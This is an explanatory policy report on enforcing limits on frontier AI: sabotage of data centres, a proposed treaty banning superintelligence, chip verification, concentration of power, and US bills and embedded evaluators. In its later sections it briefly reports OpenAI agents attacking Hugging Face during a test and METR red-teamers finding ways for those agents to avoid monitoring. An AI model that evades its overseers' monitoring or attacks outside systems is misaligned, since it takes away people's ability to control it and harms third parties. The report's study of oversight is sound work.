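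Russia and Ukraine then attacked each other's data centres on a larger scale. Reuters' *Russia steps up attacks on Ukraine's digital infrastructure, Kyiv says* reports that, according to Ukraine's prime minister, Russia struck ten data centres in Kyiv in September alone. One attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households. Between 8 and 11 October, drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The third attack, in the city of Vladimir, disrupted more than 80 services as well as banking apps, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. It also damaged electrical substations, and parts of the city lost power, heating and water.

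The Ukrainian attacks are a rare test of how bombing affects an AI project, because the first site hit, at Sasovo, held two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI models. President Zelensky said Ukraine was retaliating for similar Russian attacks. Russia is far from the leading edge of AI, and no one has suggested that Ukraine was trying to prevent a Russian superintelligence.

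The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, because sanctions make the supercomputers' American-designed chips hard to replace. Yandex later said that the supercomputers had survived and that it had moved all three to new sites, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground*. Yandex had reason to play down the damage, but if its account is true, the attack displaced the AI work while civilians lost everyday services. But two of the data centres stayed offline, and the researcher Oleg Shakirov expected repairs to be slow and expensive.

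Backups also limit what an attacker can achieve. Ukraine kept government services running from copies stored abroad and underground, even after Russia knocked out several data centres in Kyiv, according to UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*. Government records are much easier to spread across sites than the tightly linked chips needed to train a frontier model, so Ukraine's success doesn't prove that an AI developer could do the same.

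Many attacks on data centres may be illegal. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war quoted in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, says that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A site that runs military AI tools might qualify. Two of the Yandex sites that Ukraine struck ran ordinary cloud services as well as AI work. Moving data centres away from cities, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, would protect people from explosions but not from losing services that run on the same machines as the AI.

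### How the threat could militarise AI

A government that expects sabotage has reason to harden an AI project, hide it or take it over from the company that runs it. Wildeford and Delaney describe such a strategy, in which the United States would fortify its AI development, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements. Each step would make it harder for rivals to see what the project was doing, which would increase the false alarms that make an attack look rational.

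Governments have responded in this way to real attacks. The Emirates had planned a single 26-square-kilometre AI campus with a capacity of 5 gigawatts. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened the campus in a video that purportedly showed its location. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, with interceptors against drones and missiles and some buildings underground. Officials may put the most sensitive computers, such as those the military uses, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

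Russia has gone further towards state control. A decree that President Putin signed in August 2026 lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. The Record reports that the decree also affects data centres (*Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*). In October the digital ministry recommended underground sites, camouflage and drone defences, according to The Kyiv Independent (*Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*). Yandex has blurred its data centres on its own online maps, though The Insider could not establish when or why (*Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*).

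Burying a small data centre is affordable. UA.News puts the extra cost in Russia at 30 to 40 per cent. But experts expect Russia to build only five to ten underground sites by 2031, each with a capacity of 5 to 10 megawatts. Their combined capacity would be at most 100 megawatts, a fiftieth of that of the planned Emirati campus. This supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument that a state would find it very hard to bury a frontier project.

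These governments were reacting to drones and missiles in a war, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of how states would react to a threat of sabotage over superintelligence. But it does reveal a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja would consider a state's hostile intentions confirmed if it hardened its AI development while refusing talks and transparency. The Emirates have reason to disperse and bury their data centres simply to protect them from attack, and any country within range of enemy drones could soon have the same reason. A rival would find it hard to tell such precautions from preparations for a bid for dominance.

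Militarisation can also happen without any threat of sabotage, so MAIM can't be the only cause of closer ties between AI companies and armed forces. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to lease land to private data-centre developers, and in March 2026 two companies won the right to build on federal land in Texas and Utah, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026). The military wants computing power, and developers may find it easier to build on land that has long been exempt from many pollution rules. In a legal filing supporting Grok's maker in a dispute over permits, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called the model's availability a matter of "paramount national security".

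Stanley also wrote that the military had used Grok to launch more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The filing was meant to win the company an exemption, so it may overstate how much the military relied on the model. But if Grok did contribute that much, an enemy could argue under Mačák's test that the data centres running it are lawful targets, even if they also serve civilians.

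## A proposed worldwide ban on superintelligence and who would enforce it

Under MAIM, each state would decide for itself when a rival's AI project had become dangerous enough to sabotage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a treaty that would set limits in advance, require inspections and authorise attacks on anyone who broke the limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until developers know how to build it safely.

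Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that is very pessimistic about superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should act even if the chance of extinction is only 10 per cent, because governments accept far less risk from nuclear power. They concede that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist.

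### What members could no longer do

The main limit applies to the number of computing operations that go into training a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden without a special exception |
| More than 10^23 added to a model from before the treaty | Forbidden |

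The proposed ceiling on training compute is low enough to rule out models like China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The European Union presumes a "systemic risk" only above 10^25. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and to leave a margin in case training methods improve. People could keep using existing models.

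Members would also have to register their chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to stand in a declared site open to inspectors. Members would have 120 days to find and list all such clusters. The figure of 16 fits the time that a training run takes:

t = C / (n × r)

Here C is the number of operations, n the number of chips and r the useful operations per second per chip, about 10^15 for an H100 in good conditions. Sixteen chips need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore exceed the reporting threshold unnoticed, but would need much longer to train a forbidden model.

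The draft would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose systems, on spreading training over many sites and on more efficient AI chips. The coalition would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue. To check that scientists obeyed, the coalition could interview them, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, although some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

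An Executive Council would run the coalition. At first only the United States and China would sit on it, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under a director-general would register chips, inspect sites and propose changes to the thresholds. Other coalition members could suggest amendments to the treaty, but the council could adopt or ignore them without a vote. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would have no seat, but Scher and colleagues hope it would accept inspections under a side arrangement, as it does for nuclear material.

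### Force against violators and outsiders

A country under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

Any member with credible evidence could take such action without asking the council first. It would have to try milder measures beforehand, except in an emergency. It would also have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

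Countries that never signed would face the same threat of attack, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A neutral country that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore, in principle, become a target, although an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. But most such alliances defend their members against armies, and a neutral country with a data centre would be unlikely to see itself as an aggressor.

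The council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Their promise not to retaliate against each other is also hard to believe, since either country would have to keep it just after a strike on one of its own data centres.

Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 among their precedents. Both countries shut inspectors out after the attacks. Such a reaction would do more harm to a treaty that relies on inspectors at every large data centre than it did to nuclear inspections.

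### Checking chips and checking people

Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100, yet the treaty would cover clusters of 17 chips. A full register would also have to include the chips smuggled into China, which their owners have already taken steps to conceal.

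Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several methods. A data centre could log its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. Engineers could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when answering users' questions, so a site with slow connections could run a chatbot but not train one efficiently. Inspectors would not need to read anyone's code to use this method.

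Most of the verification methods were not ready in 2024 and needed years of development. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chips that could report their own use, and expected versions that could resist tampering by a state to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site all the time, or the chips would have to stay off. Scher and Thiergart accept using people in place of technology. This makes verification possible sooner but also more intrusive. The Chinese government would have reason to worry about American inspectors in its data centres, given how American intelligence used UNSCOM.

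Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that any such scheme can work. He argues that nuclear inspectors have enrichment plants and uranium to examine, while a training run on rented computers looks from outside like weather forecasting. This is too pessimistic about chips, because inspectors inside a data centre can learn much more than they could from satellite images, and the supply of chips is easier to watch than the supply of nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, but only one to three for many steps in making an AI chip.

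Koonin's argument is stronger for research, because a few scientists with a new idea don't need a large building. He expects open societies to comply visibly while closed ones treat compliance as optional. The Soviet Union set a bad precedent when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years.

The draft would protect and shelter whistleblowers and let members request surprise inspections of suspicious sites. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. However, the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. These are the two countries most able to build superintelligence, and they would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and the permanent inspectors at declared sites to catch each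 other.

### How work would move under a cap

Like China's shortage of chips, a cap on computing would push developers to get more out of each operation. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines this problem in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. If the leaders stood still while the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a secret project with a share s of their computing power would catch up after

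8 × log₂(1/s) months

With a tenth of the leaders' computing power, it would need about 27 months, and with a hundredth, about 53. The real delay might be longer, because a ban would leave researchers with fewer chips for experiments and fewer colleagues to learn from. It might be shorter if AI systems did more of the research.

The same trend would weaken the chip register. Scher and colleagues put the yearly improvement at a factor of three. To catch equally capable training runs, the threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and two after the second. After three years, inspectors would have to monitor single chips, and soon after that, ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers wrong even if it were possible, so they want to restrict the research itself.

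Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but this legal definition does not help inspectors find them. Other developers might look for new methods that need few chips, or for ways to get better results from existing models without retraining them. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much, but they wrote that in August 2025, before Fable 5 and the other models of 2026. They accept that if existing models could do this, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train new ones.

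Each of these moves gives the enforcer a reason to watch more closely. Carlsmith writes that being highly confident that nobody was secretly working on better algorithms would require surveillance that is "extremely scary in itself". He thinks a large coalition could control chips well enough to hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

### The argument that enforcement concentrates power

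The fear that AI safety rules would give too much power to a few people is older than the draft treaty. Jeremy Howard attacked a proposal to license the developers of frontier models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He argued that people inside the licensed companies would have the full models while everyone else got only a restricted service, and that the board granting the licences would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He preferred to let everyone have open models and to regulate harmful uses.

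His argument assumed that the licensed companies would keep building stronger models. A ban that stopped everyone would avoid that result, but it would need an enforcer strong enough to overrule companies and armies that badly wanted to break it. Supporters often compare AI chips with uranium, which governments have controlled for decades without creating a dictatorship, but controlling chips would give an authority more power. Civilian uranium has essentially one large use, making electricity, and nobody needs to monitor how people use that electricity. AI chips serve hospitals, banks and newspapers directly, so an authority that decides what large clusters may compute holds power over all of them. A government already inclined to weaken its courts and elections could use that power to stay in office permanently.

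Pressure for exceptions would make the position more valuable. Koonin points out that a ban on developing AI, unlike a ban on nuclear weapons, would require voters to give up benefits such as better cancer diagnosis and faster drug discovery. The draft lets the technical body allow training above the ceiling for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and anything else the director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. A company with such permission could build what its competitors could not, so it would have a strong reason to please the officials who granted it, as American developers had in 2026 when the government's release tests were secret.

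Carlsmith explains why the problem is worse between countries than within one. The US Federal Aviation Administration can certify an aircraft without building any itself, and manufacturers trust it not to pass their designs to a competitor. No neutral body plays that role between the United States and China. An international regulator would need to see how an American model worked to judge whether it was safe, and American officials would assume that some of the regulator's staff reported to Beijing.

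There are a few ways out of this difficulty. The rivals could share their methods freely, which would end much of the competition and lead towards a single project. One country could become strong enough to impose limits on the others without showing them anything. Or everyone could withhold approval for further development, leaving the ban with no orderly end. Carlsmith still supports serious work on international restraint, but he fears it could do more harm than good, mainly because of the first two possibilities.

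### Mutual limits, an agency or a single project

How much power a regime concentrates depends on who may build advanced AI once the rules are in force. Proposals differ widely on this.

| | Mutual limits between rivals | International agency | One joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build beyond the limit | Nobody, apart from agreed exceptions | Developers in countries that pass inspection | Only the project |
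| Who decides | Each rival, through a veto | The agency and the countries that make chips | The project's governing members |
| Main danger | Collapse into a race, or two powers that rule the rest | Leaked secrets, and favouritism in who gets chips | Whoever captures the project has no competitor |

The draft treaty is mainly a set of mutual limits, with a technical agency to administer them. Such limits can hold without much trust if each side fears the technology itself. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does and 10 per cent if both go slowly. Suppose its leaders value extinction at 0, a world under their own control at 1 and a shared world at m. If the rival holds back, racing ahead is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × m, so they do better to hold back if m is above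 0.56. In an ordinary arms race each side gains by building regardless of what the other does, but here each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. This result depends on how great leaders believe the danger is, and a leader who put it at 5 per cent would race.

Under Belfield's proposal, each government would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would check that it did so properly. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Developers could go on competing, and the agency would stay separate from the technology by building none itself. But the scheme would depend on the countries that control the chip supply, above all the United States. A country that failed the inspection would lose its access to frontier AI and might well suspect political motives. The agency would also run into Carlsmith's problem as soon as it had to examine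 a rival's secrets.

Under the most centralised proposals, a single project would do all the building. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models this project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly, in law or in practice, on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person). Forethought also wants the project to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Belfield suggests a joint venture between the United States, its allies and their companies, which could later reach agreements with adversaries.

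A single project has no competitor to race and no secrets to keep from its own members, so it can wait when a system looks unsafe. But if its safeguards failed, nobody outside the project would have a comparable system to resist with. A monopoly led by one country would be especially dangerous for the others, because that country's soldiers and police would guard the data centres.

Mutual limits look safest for everyone outside the two leading powers as long as neither power builds anything new. They are also the hardest to maintain, because they offer no agreed way to move forward. Scher and colleagues list a single development project under worldwide monitoring among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, so a treaty that initially forbids everyone to build superintelligence could eventually allow one organisation to build it.

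### How far the replies hold

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their regime. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a serious point, but it is in tension with MIRI's main claim that nobody can control a superintelligence built with present methods. If that claim is right, those people would gain no lasting power from it. The reply is most persuasive to readers who think control is possible and therefore worry less about extinction.

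A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let x be the chance of extinction without a ban and a the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Let y and b be the same chances with a ban, and let w measure how bad such a dictatorship would be compared with extinction. The ban is better when

x + w × a > y + w × b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban cuts the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but raises the chance of dictatorship from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the ban is worth having, because the total falls from 15 to 12. If dictatorship is twice as bad as extinction, perhaps because it would involve endless suffering, its chance counts double and the total rises from 20 to 22, so the ban does more harm than good. Scher and colleagues think a ban would lower the chance of dictatorship, in which case it would reduce both risks.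 Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the critics' case depends on a ban clearly raising the chance of dictatorship.

Defenders also argue that mutual inspection spreads control. It does between the United States and China, because inspectors from both countries must sign, so neither could secretly approve a large training run at a declared site. Other members get much less protection, since they have no vote on the council and could not stop the two from agreeing on an exception that suited them both. Military sites are another weak point. The draft allows more technical monitoring but less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, where a government would be most likely to keep a system for its own use.

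A ban without exceptions would largely keep superintelligence from everyone, but it would not remove the AI that already exists. Companies that trained large models before the treaty could keep selling them, while a newcomer could not legally train anything comparable. The ban would therefore keep today's leading companies ahead for as long as it lasted. Open-weight models would weaken this effect, since anyone with enough chips at a monitored site could run them.

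Exceptions for safety research weaken the reply further. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of a pause should be to learn how to make AI safe, largely by using AI systems that do research faster than people. That research needs capable models and a lot of computing power, so whoever hosted it would have the best systems in the world. A government could reduce the danger by spreading the work over several countries, publishing every exception with its reasons and making each one expire, and Carlsmith suggests similar safeguards for the regime as a whole. These safeguards would make abuse easier to notice, but publishing an exception for a medical model would not reveal what else its owner had learned from training it.

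### How the ban would end

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the limits once AI safety researchers have built up years of success and agree that their methods work. The council would have to consent, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in force for everybody, including for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preserving a lead in older models.

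Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty because it had achieved its aim. Their exit terms mainly cover members that want to leave early. Finke compares several conditions for loosening a cap on AI training. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers can spend the last year preparing for a rush. Accidents are easy to count, but someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause them deliberately. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate measure, but experts do not yet agree on how to define it.

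Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This reverses the draft's default, because a country that wanted to race could make the limits lapse by refusing both the conditions and the extension. A short treaty makes permanent control less likely but gives more power to the least cautious member.

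Carlsmith offers a way to decide how long to delay superintelligence. Each year about 0.75 per cent of people die, some of whom safe superintelligence might have saved, and he puts the yearly risk of a human catastrophe from other causes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, at roughly 0.1 per cent. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations receive. He expects this test to be easy to meet in the first years and harder later. Finke would raise the cap in steps, which would also reduce the danger of a sudden jump once developers could use the chips and ideas they had saved up.

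A member might also leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to withdraw, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. A member that saw an outsider start to build one could then leave in time to compete. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

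Scher and colleagues want countries to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, so that the remaining members have time to react. In that time the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines, and afterwards it could still face attack if it worked towards superintelligence. The council could probably impose these terms on a small country, but nobody could impose them on the United States or China without risking a war. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger guarantee, in which each superpower could permanently shut off the other's chips remotely. The dispute over possible backdoors in Nvidia's chips suggests how hard it would be to agree on this.

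## How an enforcement regime for AI could be designed and evaluated

A regulator can avoid some side effects of enforcement by deciding, before any emergency, when it may act, how long its orders last and who can overrule it. The draft treaty on superintelligence does this poorly, because it leaves review of each attack to a council on which the two most likely attackers hold vetoes. But safeguards also have drawbacks, usually delay, and a regime with too many might never stop anything.

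### Design choices and their costs

| Design choice | Harm it should reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold written into law | Officials favour or punish particular companies | Technology outgrows the threshold |
| Written reasons | Officials hide their motives | Reasons may help attackers |
| Time limit | A temporary order becomes permanent | A developer can wait it out |
| Graduated penalties | A shutdown hits users when a fine would do | Too slow for a sudden danger |
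| Appeal | A mistaken order stays in force | Delay while judges learn the subject |
| Evaluator separate from enforcer | Officials use inspections for other purposes | Slower exchange of information |
| Two bodies must approve the strongest powers | One official misuses the regime | One refusal can leave a real danger in place |

A legal threshold helps only if it covers the danger that prompted it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might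 not have covered it.

A time limit needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. The American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a new model, extendable once by another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects developers from officials who stall, but it would also let dangerous models through if the agency were understaffed.

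Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) makes the best-known case for graduated penalties. It describes a pyramid of measures that starts with persuasion at the bottom and rises through warnings, fines and prosecution to suspending or revoking a licence. The regulator moves up only while the company resists and moves back down when the company cooperates. The severe measures at the top make persuasion more effective, and the middle steps make the threat believable, because a company may doubt that a regulator would shut down a popular product over a minor breach.

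The Kill Switch Act has graduated penalties, with fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on frontier AI, had fewer steps when its sponsors introduced it in July. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, welcomed the bill but asked for milder powers that the government could use before a catastrophe was imminent. Gradual escalation works best when a regulator can safely wait. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, a warning letter is useless, and the regulator has to start with its strongest powers.

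Requiring a second body to approve shutdowns would prevent some wrongful ones but also block some justified ones. Suppose that each of two bodies would wrongly approve a shutdown in 10 per cent of harmless cases and rightly approve one in 90 per cent of dangerous cases. If both must agree and they judge independently, wrongful shutdowns fall to 1 per cent of harmless cases, but the regime misses 19 per cent of dangerous cases instead of 10. In practice, both bodies would probably read the same intelligence report and make some of the same mistakes, so the second approval would prevent fewer wrongful shutdowns than in this example. One compromise is to let a single official order a shutdown for a few days and require the second body's consent for anything longer.

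Separating evaluators from enforcers matters most where inspectors depend on cooperation, as UNSCOM's experience in Iraq showed. Air-crash investigation is a model, because pilots speak more freely to people who cannot fine them. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a similar proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, under which a board would investigate major cyber and AI incidents but could not regulate anyone. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings.

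### How the UN added review to a blacklist

The UN's list of people linked to al-Qaeda shows how an enforcer can add a form of appeal after it has started using its powers. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Neither told him what the evidence was. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze, ruling that the EU had violated his rights to a hearing, judicial review and property. European governments then risked having to disobey either the Security Council or their own courts.

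In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. At first the committee could remove a name only if every member agreed. Since June 2011, a name recommended for removal has come off the list after 60 days unless every member agrees to keep it or one member refers the case to the full Council.

By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson's office had completed roughly 100 cases. Well over half ended in removal, and the committee had not overridden a recommendation to remove a name. These results suggest that the review influences who stays on the list. They don't show how many of the original listings were mistaken, because the Ombudsperson looks at current evidence and people may have cut their ties with al-Qaeda since being listed. People with strong cases may also be more likely to apply.

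Governments can withhold secret evidence from the Ombudsperson, who cannot award compensation, and people on most other UN sanctions lists cannot use the procedure. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, after 11 years. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him again and held that the UN's improved procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection.

A normal case takes about eight months, but the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. A review body for AI would have to start within hours and have staff cleared to see the secret evidence. The 2011 rule would be easier to copy. A shutdown order could lapse after a week unless an independent panel voted to continue it, so that delay would disadvantage the enforcer.

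### The three main bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in force.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft |
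|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary |
| On what test | "Imminent catastrophic risk", in the July text | Approval needed before each release | Government safety standards; "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders |
| Who examines models | Licensed private organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
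| Check on the decider | Legal definition of catastrophic risk; private assessors | Private assessors | A promise of due process |
| Status, early December | Revised without its Republican co-author | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

The July version of FRONTIER has the clearest test. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's conduct made such a risk imminent, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

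This definition partly answers an objection from David Sacks, the former White House adviser. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports his prediction that regulators will hold back models until companies deal with what officials consider disinformation. Under FRONTIER's test, officials who wanted to hold back a model because they disliked its political answers would have to connect those answers to deaths, injuries or property damage, though they would still have to decide what "imminent" meant.

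Trahan announced changes to FRONTIER in November. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their successors, and override only state laws weaker than the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

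MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. That might still be an improvement, since a developer could cite the statute when an official asked for something else. But officials would have more chances to demand favours if every release needed a licence than if they only had the power to stop the rare dangerous model.

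The SAFE AI draft comes from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Their outline, described in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises strong oversight with due process. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the outline leaves open what would count as evidence of a serious and immediate danger. The draft's timetable makes this worse. The commerce secretary would gain the emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, one political appointee could use that power before the government had finished writing its safety standards or placed its evaluators.

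All three bills would also leave enforcement with a department whose main job is to promote American business. A separate agency would have fewer conflicting aims. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the White House was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. That model would give the industry more influence, however.

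An ordinary statute would add court review, which was missing in June. Federal courts can normally review an agency's final orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law. A Senate draft reported in September would go further by expressly letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

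The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it would normally need, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. President Trump has dismissed the calls for regulation, so a bill that became law would probably be weaker than these three.

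### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have let in outside evaluators without waiting for a law to require it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

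These evaluators have been willing to publish findings that embarrass the companies they evaluate. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR reported in October that researchers with deep access had found several ways for OpenAI's agents to avoid its monitoring. When their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models, without a court case, fine or shutdown, and without any customer losing access.

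The companies let the evaluators in voluntarily, and the evaluators cannot stop a release. A company with something to hide can decline to sign an agreement or let one expire. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues for a law that requires independent monitors at every frontier company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for embedded evaluators and for government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

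A legal duty raises the question of who should employ the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with only about five frontier companies to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It adds that the effectiveness of an approval requirement depends on the agency's staff and tools. Private assessors can look for new testing methods and compete for work, but they have a reason to be lenient if companies choose and pay them. FRONTIER would limit this danger by letting the government revoke an assessor's licence.

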